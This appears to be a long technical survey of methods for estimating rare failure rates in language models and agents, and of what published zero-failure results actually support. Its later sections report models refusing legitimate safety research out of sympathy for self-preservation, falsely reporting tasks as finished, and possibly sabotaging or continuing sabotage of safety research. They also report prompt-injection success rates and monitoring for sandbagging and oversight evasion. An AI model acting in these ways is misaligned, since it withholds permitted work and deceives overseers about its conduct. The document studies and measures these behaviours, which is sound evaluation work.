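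In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested the methods on 256 target tokens for each kind of input and found that the importance-sampling estimates for the rarest targets were often zero. They also criticise how the original study scored the methods. Its scoring rule could not handle a zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a correction fitted to the true rates, which someone testing a model before release would not have.

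Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful answers, where the randomness is in what the model writes. They drew samples from an altered copy of the model that refused harmful requests less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven, so they used 10% of the requests to choose its strength. They then compared up to 1,000 weighted samples per request with 10,000 ordinary ones, using the same 313 requests and five models as in their study of repeated sampling. Importance sampling reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. It also did at least as well as ordinary sampling in estimating how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, with the largest gains where these behaviors were rarest.

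The ordinary samples were a weak standard for the rarest answers. If harmful answers occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the samples contain one on average, and more than a third of the time they contain none. The comparison also left out every request for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, which is where a proposal could miss failures without anyone noticing. Some of the later estimates are far too low for the researchers to check. For one request, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 1 in 200 billion.

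Yang and colleagues chose events whose true rates they could calculate, such as a given word appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Adding up the rare word's probability at each step of an ordinary text, until the word appears, gives an unbiased estimate of its rate, even if the word never appears in that text. For the rarest words reported, the error was about 1%. No similar calculation exists for an event like deleting the wrong folder.

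The study covered 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For each event, the researchers trained a copy of the model to produce it more often and penalised the copy for departing from the original. They measured how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. Ordinary sampling needs about 3 divided by the true rate, the same number as in the rule of three, because the main risk is seeing no events at all.

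For words that appear in 50-token texts from GPT-2 at rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training the proposal took another 38,400 texts. Counting all the computation, importance sampling was still more than 800 times as efficient.

The advantage disappears for more common events. The next table shows the results for three words that had to appear in a given order in ten tokens of GPT-2's text:

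| Words, in order | True rate | Ordinary samples | Proposal samples | Efficiency gain, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 386 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

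At a failure rate near 1 in 10,000, the training made importance sampling use more than twice as much compute as ordinary sampling. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest gain was 11, because the proposal had to cover all six possible orders.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is also a loose standard for a safety claim. An estimate of one in a billion would meet it even if the true rate were one in 100 million. Yang and colleagues chose a measure that counts errors in factors of ten because the usual measure, mean squared error, penalizes underestimates lightly. Relative to the true rate, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared error of 81. In one of their tests, mean squared error improved most for the event with the worst estimates, which were mostly far too low.

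A method that works for one kind of event may not work for another. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, combined samples from several altered distributions to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried that method on their single-word events, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

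### From short texts to agents

These experiments used short texts or single answers, and an agent's run is much longer. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences build up. Suppose that at every token the real agent chooses between two options with equal probability, while the proposal chooses them 52% and 48% of the time. The expected weights then give these effective sample sizes:

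| Tokens in the run | Effective sample size as a share of the runs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 9 million |

Yang and colleagues found that their gains held up from 10 to 50 tokens, but an agent may write thousands. Testers can limit this problem by using the altered model for only part of the run. Angell and colleagues let the altered model write the beginning of some answers and the real model write the rest. Every ratio after the switch is 1, so the weight stops changing. To do this for an agent, testers would have to know roughly where in a run the failure begins.

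Importance sampling also requires the probability of every token under both models, including any hidden reasoning the agent writes before acting. A developer has these probabilities, but an outside tester who can only send requests to a commercial model usually doesn't, and can't build this kind of proposal without access to the model's internals.

The testers don't need to know the probability of a tool's or user's reply if that reply would be the same whichever model was running. For example, if the file server responds to a given command in the same way for both models, the probability of its response is the same in P(y) and Q(y) and cancels. Angell and colleagues use this to outline a version for conversations, in which a simulated user replies to the model and only the model's own words enter the weight. The result is the model's failure rate with simulated users, and real users may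 behave differently.

The cancellation doesn't help when the rare event comes from outside the model. If the agent deletes the wrong folder only when the server times out halfway through a command, making the model more careless won't make timeouts more common. The testers would have to cause more timeouts and know how often they happen in real use. They would also have to run the proposal on copies of the folders, because it is designed to delete files.

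A single grader error can also greatly inflate the estimate. In the worked example, failing runs have a weight of 1/5,000, but harmless runs have a weight of about 2, because the proposal produces them half as often as the real agent does. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless run among the 500, that run adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, raising it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 240. Testers can guard against this by reading every flagged run with a large weight.

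When the grader misses failures, the estimate is too low, as in ordinary testing. The proposal produces many actual failures for checking the grader's sensitivity, but these may be easier to spot than the real agent's failures.

### When the proposal produces no failures

If none of the runs from the proposal fails, the importance-sampling estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, as with the textbook interval. The rule of three bounds only the failure rate under the proposal. After 500 runs without a failure, that rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

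To turn this into a bound for the real agent, the testers need to know how much the proposal raises the probability of failure. If every possible failing run is at least c times as likely under the proposal, N clean runs under the proposal give an upper bound of 3/(cN) on the real agent's failure rate. With c at 100, 500 clean runs would give a bound of about 1 in 17,000. But c has to hold for all failures, including kinds nobody has seen, and a proposal that makes one kind a thousand times as likely may make another kind rarer.

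Testers can guarantee a value of c by drawing a share of the runs from the real agent. If that share is 10%, c is at least 0.1, and the upper bound after 500 clean runs is 6%. This is ten times the bound if all 500 runs had come from the real agent, because only the 50 or so that did count towards the guarantee. Mixing in the real model at each token, as Angell and colleagues do, meets the support condition but gives a much weaker guarantee for long runs. Even if the real model has a 90% share at every token, after 100 tokens a failing run could be 38,000 times less likely under the proposal than under the real model.

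A result of zero failures can still be useful evidence if the proposal has a record of finding failures. Suppose the same kind of alteration made an older version of the agent delete files in half its runs, and the new version deletes no files in 500 runs. The new version probably differs in a way that matters. It may be safer, or the alteration may not work on it.

Every target token had a known rate above zero, so the zeros that Parulekar and Liu found must have been failed searches. Testers looking for a real safety failure have no known rates to check their zeros against.

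## Estimating rare failures by splitting runs and by extrapolation

*Splitting* spends more of the test on runs that have started to go wrong, instead of altering the agent to fail more often as importance sampling does. The testers choose intermediate levels that a run passes on its way to a failure, and the failure rate is the product of the chances of getting from each level to the next. The milestone method uses the same product, but splitting doesn't require anyone to build the starting states, because the agent reaches them itself.

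Suppose the company's agent deletes the wrong files after passing three earlier levels: it finds two folders with similar names, opens the wrong one, and marks files there for deletion. The deletion is the fourth level. If the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching each level from the one before, the test works like this:

1. Run the agent 1,000 times. About 100 runs find two similar folders. Save a copy of each at that moment, including the files, the transcript and the agent's notes.
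2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved copies, ten from each. They differ because the model chooses its words at random. About 100 open the wrong folder, and the testers save those.
3. Do the same for the last two levels.
4. Multiply the four shares. The estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

The test takes 4,000 runs, most of them partial, so at $2 a run it costs at most $8,000. If all the runs were independent, the relative error would be √(4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 19%. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 runs for the same accuracy, and 4,000 ordinary runs would have a 67% chance of producing no failures.

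The runs are not fully independent, since ten share each starting point. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the estimate as unbiased under ideal independent sampling, and requires each saved copy to hold everything the simulator needs to restart. That is hard for an agent that uses outside services. Testers can restore a folder but not unsend an email, so they need simulated versions of such services.

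If none of the last 1,000 runs deletes anything, the estimated failure rate is zero. The rule of three then puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the final step alone, if the runs count as 1,000 trials. If runs from the same copy always end the same way, there are only 100 trials and the limit is 3%. Multiplying these limits by the first three shares gives an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 3 or 30 in a million, but neither figure allows for error in those shares. The product also leaves out failures that skip a level. For example, an agent could delete the home directory while setting up a temporary folder, without ever opening a folder with a similar name.

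Testers can choose the levels as the runs progress. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed-level splitting from *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which keeps a fixed share of the runs, those that have advanced furthest, and sets the next level at the point they have reached. In *subset simulation*, the tester creates new cases by making small random changes to the surviving ones. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million ordinary samples, compared with about 100,000 using subset simulation.

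### Weighted ensemble sampling

Splitting can also work without levels that every failure must pass. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapt a method that physicists introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It keeps a fixed number, N, of partly written answers:

1. Give each answer a weight of 1/N.
2. Extend every answer by a few tokens, using the original model.
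3. Group the answers by a signal of how likely they are to end in a failure.
4. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing answers from the group at random, with chances proportional to their weights. Some answers get several copies and others disappear.
5. Share the group's total weight equally among its new members.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the answers are nearly complete, then let the model finish them. Add up the weights of those that contain a failure.

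Suppose 2 of 100 answers look risky. The risky answers and the rest each get 50 places, so the 2 risky answers become 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004. If 5 of these copies end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

The estimate is unbiased for any grouping. An answer with weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, gets n · w/W copies on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so the copies' combined weight averages w, the answer's original weight. All new text comes from the original model, so the copying doesn't change the average result.

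But a poor grouping makes the estimate noisy. If one group mixes an answer that is about to turn toxic with hundreds of harmless ones, the random draw will probably drop it. If the draw keeps that answer, it may carry a large weight and push the estimate far too high.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For one opening sentence, about 1 story in 81,000 turned toxic. Each method was limited to 14,336 samples. The table gives each method's share of estimates that were zero and its efficiency relative to ordinary sampling. The figures for ordinary sampling were calculated from the toxicity rate, and the efficiencies of the two proposal methods come from the published spread of their estimates.

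| Method | Estimates of zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by the model's internal state, then by toxicity | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling as in Angell and colleagues | 10.9% | about 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which learns to steer the text towards failure | 12.5% | about 0.5 |

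Grouping partial stories by their toxicity so far rarely produced an estimate of zero, but it was still less accurate than ordinary sampling. The toxicity score is a poor predictor early on because a story's first few words seldom show whether it will turn toxic. The model's internal state is a better early predictor. Even the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and its estimates were typically off by more than the true rate. The reference rate is also uncertain by about 28%, since it comes from roughly 13 toxic stories among a million.

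In a second experiment, on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best weighted ensemble came closest to the reference rate in each of the three categories in the main results. In the rarest category, requests about illegal goods, twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave an estimate of zero when the reference rate was 1 in 400. Ordinary sampling could measure a rate that high, so we can learn little from this experiment about very rare failures.

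Weighted ensembles that use the internal state have a clearer advantage when testers change the definition of failure after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference rate for another opening sentence from 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 3,500. The two proposal methods reused their old samples and gave estimates about 60% too low, because they had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The weighted ensembles' estimates were within about 2% of the reference rate. A company that later decides to count emptied files as well as deleted ones would face the same problem.

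### Sampling whole texts, prompts and internal states

Dorman and colleagues start from a complete text rather than a partial one. Their method, *transition path sampling*, cuts the text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours higher scores on the behaviour of interest. Over thousands of steps, the texts move towards the rare behaviour. They repeat this with a stronger preference for high scores each time, then calculate how much weight each text should have under the original model.

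In a study of hard-to-read stories, about 4.2 million ordinary samples included none in many of the most extreme score ranges, so ordinary sampling estimated the probability of those ranges as zero. Path sampling produced samples in those ranges using about the same number of generated tokens. The hardest texts often repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model assigned quite high probability to this repetition.

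Dorman and colleagues also give 96% intervals, but these assume that the program has run long enough. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly their full size, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. The method also needs a score that rises gradually. For a behaviour that most texts don't show, testers would have to construct a smoother score that tends to rise with the behaviour.

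Parulekar and Liu apply splitting in *activation space*, the space of internal numbers a model computes before choosing a token. They score each set of numbers by how close it comes to making the model output a chosen rare token. Their method discards the low-scoring sets, copies the rest and moves the copies by small random steps, keeping their scores above the current threshold. This avoids many of the zero estimates that importance sampling gave on the same benchmark.

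It does this with a distribution fitted to the model's normal internal states. If the distribution fits poorly in the extremes, the estimate will also be poor. The program may also count internal states that no text could produce. The models had only one to four layers. Parulekar and Liu say their method does not certify safety.

Testers without access to a model's internals can apply splitting to prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, look for prompts that produce extremely long answers. They turn random numbers into token strings, keep the prompts with the longest answers, and vary them. This worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimated probabilities apply only to these artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as deployment rates.

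Most of these methods need someone to define progress towards failure. Wang and colleagues instead learn it from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. For attempts to get around a language model's safety training, their average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. They also prove a limit on how far the final estimate can exceed the true probability, provided that the estimate at each level is not too high on average. The final estimate could still be far too low.

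### Scoring estimates of very small rates

To compare such methods, researchers need a penalty for each wrong estimate. The usual ones are too lenient on an estimate of zero or can't handle it at all, so Parulekar and Liu propose one that is finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p.

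The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite. Raising α increases the weight on underestimates, and at an α of about 1.5 underestimates and overestimates are weighted equally. In the next table, ε is a thousandth of the true rate, and the penalties are scaled so that they don't depend on that rate. The penalties are comparable only within a row.

| Penalty | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Zero |
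|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| New penalty, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59 |
| New penalty, α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 993 |

The best method depended on α. With α at 1.5, splitting in activation space did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. With α at 2, an older method did best. It recombines parts of different internal states as if they were independent. This method tends to overestimate, and the penalty used here penalizes overestimates lightly. Someone who must not understate a danger might reasonably prefer it, although it can still underestimate the probability of a particular failure.

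The penalty for a zero depends heavily on ε, but Parulekar and Liu found that the rankings held across four orders of magnitude of ε. A harder problem is that every such score requires the true rate. When that rate is one in a billion, the benchmark's 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four events, so the estimate used as the true rate has a relative error of 48%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

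Extrapolation uses near-failures in a small set of queries to predict failures in a larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
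3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. For n queries, set S to 1/n. The forecast score of the worst query is then −(log n + b)/a, and converting it back gives the probability.

(The paper prints b with the opposite sign in the last formula, which doesn't follow from the step before it.) The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose tail becomes a straight line on this scale.

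Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the tenth riskiest 1 in 10,000. If the testers had taken one answer to each query, they would have had about a 90% chance or better of seeing no failures. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
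| 10,000 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 18 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

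The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method doesn't give an interval that could help users identify those forecasts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword that indicated harm. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would exceed a 50% chance of harm.

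They also looked at misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The queries here were 100,000 instructions for setting up an assistant. When no instruction in the test set made the misaligned choice more likely than not, the forecast for the worst instruction in the larger set was off by an average of 14 percentage points.

The method can't produce a forecast if no query yields a harmful answer. The fit needs ten usable scores, and a query with no harmful answers in 500 samples has an estimated probability of zero, which gives no usable score. The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the fitted line continues beyond the data. A new trick that works far better than anything in the test set breaks both assumptions. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude,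 so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion goes well beyond what they tested.

Angell and colleagues supply a better input for such forecasts, because importance sampling estimates the probability of any harmful answer and not just one sentence. Their own predictions don't use a fitted tail. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability of harm no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

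1 − F(τ)^n.

They applied this to their reworded harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest, and the predictions matched well. But the random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides, which makes the new queries easier to predict. The formula can also return a false zero, because F(τ) is 1 for any τ above the highest probability in the test set, which makes the predicted chance zero for any n. Extrapolating the tail avoids this but requires assuming the tail's shape.

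### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in the access they need and in how they can go wrong:

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, no failures | Outputs | Independent trials and a reliable grader | Upper bound of about 3/n |
| Importance sampling | Token probabilities, usually the model's internals | The proposal produces every important kind of failure | Estimate |
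| Fixed-level splitting | Ability to save and restart runs | Every failure passes through the levels | Estimate |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Partial outputs; internals for the best results | The signal separates risky from harmless beginnings | Estimate |
| Path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions from chosen starting points | A gradual score and enough steps | Estimate with an approximate interval |
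| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | The model's internals | The fitted distribution matches real internal states | Estimate |
| Splitting on prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and answers | The artificial prompts are of interest | Estimate |
| Splitting with learned levels (Wang and colleagues) | Labelled failures and an encoder | No level's estimate is too high on average | Estimate, with a limit on overestimation |
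| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | A probability for each query | The tail follows a straight line, and use resembles the test | Forecast |

Only ordinary sampling gives an upper bound on the failure rate. The other unbiased methods, like importance sampling, give only a lower bound, which can show that an agent is too dangerous but not that it is safe enough.

Testers can still check a method on a milder failure that is common enough to count. The company might use the method to estimate how often its agent moves a file to the wrong folder, then compare that estimate with the rate in 5,000 ordinary runs. If the rates disagree, the company has no reason to trust the method on deletions. If they agree, the method could still miss a kind of deletion that starts differently from a misplaced file.

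## What the zeros in published agent evaluations support

Some published zeros come with enough detail to calculate an upper bound, but the bound depends on what the testers counted. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports a test of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Professional testers attacked the model in 129 browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With a set of safeguards called auto mode switched on, no attack succeeded, whether or not the model used extended reasoning.

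If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound is 2.3% on the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds in a new scenario of the same kind. If each of the 1,290 attempts counts as a trial, the bound is 0.23% per attempt, but that requires independent attempts. Anthropic's results without the safeguards suggest that attempts are far from independent. About 3.7% of those attempts succeeded, or roughly 48, all in 11 scenarios. Independent attempts with the same success rate would have succeeded in about 40 scenarios. The correlation within scenarios must therefore have been at least about 0.35. If it is similar with auto mode on, the 1,290 attempts are equivalent to about 310 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1% per attempt.

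The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than any of these bounds allow. If attacks could break 1 scenario in 100, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no successful attacks 27% of the time. Much of the result is also due to the safeguards. Without them, attacks broke another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, in 71 of the 129 scenarios, and with auto mode they broke it in none. When auto mode is off, users of Claude Cowork, the product in the test, still have a weaker safeguard, a set of probes that look for injected instructions. Anthropic did not include that setting in the comparison, so the zero does not bound the risk for those users.

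Anthropic's tests of other kinds of agent show how much a result close to zero can depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In a coding test with the probes switched on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker got 200 attempts per scenario and broke 4 of the 40 scenarios. The upper bound on the share of breakable scenarios is 21%. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, the attacker broke 1 of 14 scenarios, and the upper bound is 30%. Anthropic points out that real attackers can seldom practise on the exact target or try 200 times without anyone noticing. The scenario figures are the ones that apply to a company whose attackers can do both.

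### Other published zeros

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for zero or near-zero results in documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and took the earliest suitable claim from each developer. Three claims included a count, four had no denominator, and one developer had no suitable document. The three counts come from tests of dangerous or sensitive abilities, so a "failure" means that the agent completed the task.

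One of the claims without a denominator is Microsoft's 0% rate of self-harm defects for its model Phi-4-Mini. Singh notes that a percentage like this may not be an exact zero. One defect in 300 answers would also round to 0%. Singh adds that the missing denominators may appear elsewhere in the developers' documents, and that the selection rule prevents any estimate of how common such claims are.

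The upper bound on a small failure rate also depends on the number of trials. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker. One failure in 2,000 attacks would give an upper bound of 0.24%, while 50 in 100,000 would give 0.06%.

The next table also includes two results from AISI: its April 2026 study of research sabotage, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), and its test of Opus 5, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card. The last addition, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026), checked whether coding agents' results would still pass when rerun under an offline policy. It did not test for harmful behaviour.

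A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 independent trials with no failures, or 6,294 with two. The fifth column gives these numbers as multiples of each test's size. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, every multiple is ten times as large.

| Claim as worded | Tasks and runs | 95% bound by task | 95% bound by run, if independent | Size needed for 1 in 1,000 | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, browser attacks: "no attack succeeded" (Anthropic) | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 2.3% | 0.23% | 23 times the scenarios | Result with probes alone |
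| Opus 5, AISI test: "rarely actively continues behavior that compromises safety research" (Anthropic) | 2 failures in 1,482 samples | Unknown | 0.42% | 4 times the samples | Number of scenarios |
| Opus 5, AISI test: "does not compromise safety research in our unprompted evaluations" (Anthropic) | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Scenarios and samples |
| Opus 5, server faults: "the correct conclusion on every problem" (Anthropic) | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Number of problems |
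| Four models: "no instances of research sabotage" (Souly and colleagues) | Not stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Scenarios, samples, grader's sensitivity |
| o3-mini, task with the protein program AlphaFold: "0/10 successful rollouts" (Singh) | 1 task, 10 runs | 95% | 26% | 300 times the runs | Results on similar tasks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reverse engineering: "0/4 tasks solved" (Singh) | 4 tasks, 30 attempts each | 53% | 2.5% | 749 times the tasks | Correlation between attempts |
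| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking: "0/13 challenges solved" (Singh) | 13 tasks, 5 to 30 attempts each | 21% | 0.8% to 4.5% | 230 times the tasks | Total number of attempts |
| Coding agents: "No evaluable candidate lost its verdict" (*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*) | 110 tasks, 281 results | 2.7% | 1.1% | 27 times the tasks | Outcome of 31 other results |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: "failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks" (TechRepublic) | Percentage only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Number of attacks |

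The ability tests have the highest bounds because they use so few tasks. An agent that can solve half of all reverse-engineering tasks like the four given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail all four 6% of the time.

In the server test, Opus 5 had to work out why a job was failing from confusing evidence that might lead a careless agent to take a healthy machine out of service. The number of test problems would give an upper bound on how often Opus 5 makes that mistake. But the right decision was always to leave the machine alone, so an agent that never acts would also get a perfect score. Anthropic says the older Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

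Readers can sometimes estimate a missing denominator. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Opus 5 and found "no instances of sandbagging, malicious actions, or oversight evasion". (Sandbagging is deliberately doing badly on a test.) It did find occasional attempts to get around restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. Since even one such response would be less than 0.01% of the total, Anthropic must have monitored more than 10,000 responses. If the responses were independent and the monitor caught every malicious action, the upper bound on the rate of malicious actions would be 0.03% or lower. However, many of the responses probably belong to the same sessions, and the monitor may miss some malicious actions.

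A test can also report zero failures because it never checked anything. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automatic software release check that passed even though its tests had not run, because an empty set of results contains no violations. The paper distinguishes three reasons for a zero: the check ran and found no violation, no input could have violated the rule, or the check never ran. A zero is evidence about the failure rate only in the first case.

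Missing runs can change the result even when most of the test worked. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, 31 of the 312 results were unusable, 11 of them because they could not be reproduced even under normal conditions. Counting those 11 as losses raises the weighted loss rate from zero to 3.9%, above the 3% that the researchers had set in advance as important. They conclude that their measured rate of zero gives no assurance of safety.

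### The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study

Souly and colleagues tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The four models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each scenario combined four choices:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
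- the work involved, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

In one combination, the model being tested has to write training data that will make a model with its own name less likely to preserve itself. The tested model could sabotage the project by writing data that doesn't work.

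Another copy of Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator, played the user and made up the tools' replies. When the tested model refused or suspected a test, the evaluator could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. One sample could therefore contain several branches. Souly and colleagues measured outcomes on the last branch, on any branch, and as an average over branches.

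If no branch contains sabotage, all three measures are zero, but the upper bound depends on whether samples or branches count as trials. With 100 samples of three branches each, the bound would be 3.0% by sample and 1.0% by branch. The lower figure is hard to defend because branches of the same sample aren't independent. They share an opening, and the evaluator starts each new branch in response to what happened in the last one. Samples with the same research purpose may be related too, and the same evaluator ran them all.

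Souly and colleagues do not state how many scenarios or samples they used, so their zero gives no numerical bound. Zero cases of sabotage in 299 independent samples, with a perfect grader, would have supported an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the rate of sabotage in scenarios of this kind.

The grader was not perfect, however. A language model read the conversations and flagged a small share of them as sabotage. In the main text, Souly and colleagues say human review found all of these to be false alarms, mostly cases where the model had given reasonable grounds for a poor choice. The caption to their chart says people reviewed only a subset. The difference matters. If the grader had flagged 20 samples and people had cleared the ten they read, there could still be three real cases among the other ten. (The chance of missing all three would be about 11%.)

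Human review of flagged samples also can't find sabotage that the grader missed. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. Planted examples of sabotage could have shown what share the grader catches.

Refusals further reduce the number of real trials, because a model that openly refuses has no chance to sabotage the work in secret. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the safety research, for instance because they thought a model's wish to preserve itself was sometimes valid. When working alone, the two models often reported a task as finished without attempting it. If a model stopped without reporting the task as finished, the evaluator sent automatic reminders to continue, and the model sometimes did the work after two or three of them.

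Souly and colleagues call their results initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage. They warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, or in response to a trigger they didn't test. They also tried only a limited set of research tasks and didn't test other ways a model could cause harm. When asked, the models could often tell the sabotage scenarios from real work.

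AISI's later evaluation of Opus 5 again gives no count for ordinary sabotage scenarios, but it adds a second test with one. In this test, the model takes over a conversation in which it already appears to be sabotaging research, and the testers record whether it continues. Opus 5 continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, and Mythos 5 in 13.6% of samples. The Mythos 5 result is a positive control, since it shows that the test can provoke this behaviour and the grader can detect it. The upper bound of 0.42% for Opus 5 applies to continuing sabotage already under way, and the rate at which it starts sabotage could be higher or lower.

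### Kaur's audit of test suites and documents

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with the number of prompts needed to certify different limits on the failure rate. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. The table gives the chance that a model would pass each of five suites without a failure, treating every prompt as an independent trial.

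| Suite | Prompts | What it tests | Passes at a rate of 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Needless refusal of safe requests | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Harmful requests | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Multiple-choice safety questions | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

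Kaur assumed these failure rates rather than measuring them on the suites. The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. A perfect score on SafetyBench means that a model knows the right answers, and the subset excludes questions with highly sensitive keywords. Such a score cannot give an upper bound on how often an agent deletes the wrong files, however many questions the test has.

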